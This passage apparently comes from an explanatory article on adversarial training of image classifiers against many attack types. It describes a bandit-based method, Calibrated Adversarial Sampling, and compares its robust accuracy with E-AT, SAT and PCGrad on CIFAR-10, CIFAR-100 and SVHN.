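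Even the better of these results leave many images open to attack. At least one of the 2022 attacks defeats E-AT on about five images in six. The transfer helps, but it is not a reliable substitute for training against an expected attack.

### Training on many attack types

Running every expected attack on every batch becomes impractical when there are more than a few, so the natural extension of E-AT is to sample one at a time. In a 2026 study of 21 attacks, Wang and colleagues looked for a better way to choose the next attack.

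A first experiment measured how the attacks interfere with each other by fine-tuning an l-infinity-trained network on one attack after another, for three epochs each. Training on lp attacks improved robustness to most of the others, but training on most of the others reduced robustness to lp attacks. JPEG attacks did the most harm overall. Across all pairs, the net effect was a small loss of robustness, so training on a list of attacks one by one is a poor strategy.

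Their method, Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS), treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who has to learn which slot machines pay best while playing them. For each batch, CAS gives every attack v a score:

$$\tilde R_v=\exp(\alpha R_v)+\sqrt{\frac{2\log N}{N_v}}$$

N_v counts how often training has used attack v, and N is the total over all attacks. The square root favours attacks that training has used less often. The reward R_v combines how quickly the loss under attack v has been falling over its recent uses with v's effect on the loss under the other attacks. To measure that effect, each time another attack is used again, CAS compares the loss with that at the attack's previous use and divides credit or blame for the change among the attacks used in between.

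Suppose the l1 loss has risen from 1.2 to 1.5 since the last l1 batch, and four of the ten batches in between used JPEG attacks. The program then attributes four tenths of the rise to JPEG, which gives 0.4 × log(1.2/1.5) ≈ −0.09 before weighting by the importance of l1. It draws the next attack with a probability proportional to that attack's score times its importance weight. E-AT's rule uses only how often each attack succeeds and ignores whether training on it helps or harms robustness to the others.

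The table gives the weighted mean robust accuracy over the 21 attacks. On the two CIFAR datasets, the three lp attacks together account for half the weight. On SVHN, photographs of house numbers, the extra weight goes to snow, fog and blur. PCGrad computes all 21 gradients for every update and removes the parts that conflict.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Mean training time (seconds) |
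|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-AT's rule | 51.5 | 27.6 | 56.3 | 2,391 |
| SAT | 51.4 | 27.5 | 55.9 | 2,387 |
| CAS | 51.8 | 28.0 | 57.8 | 2,408 |
| PCGrad | 52.1 | 28.1 | 57.6 | 47,824 |

CAS improves on E-AT's rule by 0.3 to 1.4 points in almost the same time. The standard deviations are between 0.3 and 0.7, so only the gain on SVHN stands out. CAS is also 1.1 to 1.8 points more accurate on unperturbed images, but part of that may come from its loss, which gives a ninth of the weight to the unperturbed image. On CIFAR-10, against the l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks alone, CAS and E-AT's rule both reach 52.9% and SAT reaches 53.8%. The bandit therefore offers no clear benefit to someone concerned only with those three attacks.

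All of these scores are averages, which can hide poor worst-case accuracy. In Croce and Hein's test with eight unseen attacks, E-AT's mean accuracy was 40.4%, but it classified only 15.9% of images correctly under all eight. The gap could be even wider with 21 attacks, and measuring it requires a record of each attack's result on each image, as union accuracy over three norms does.
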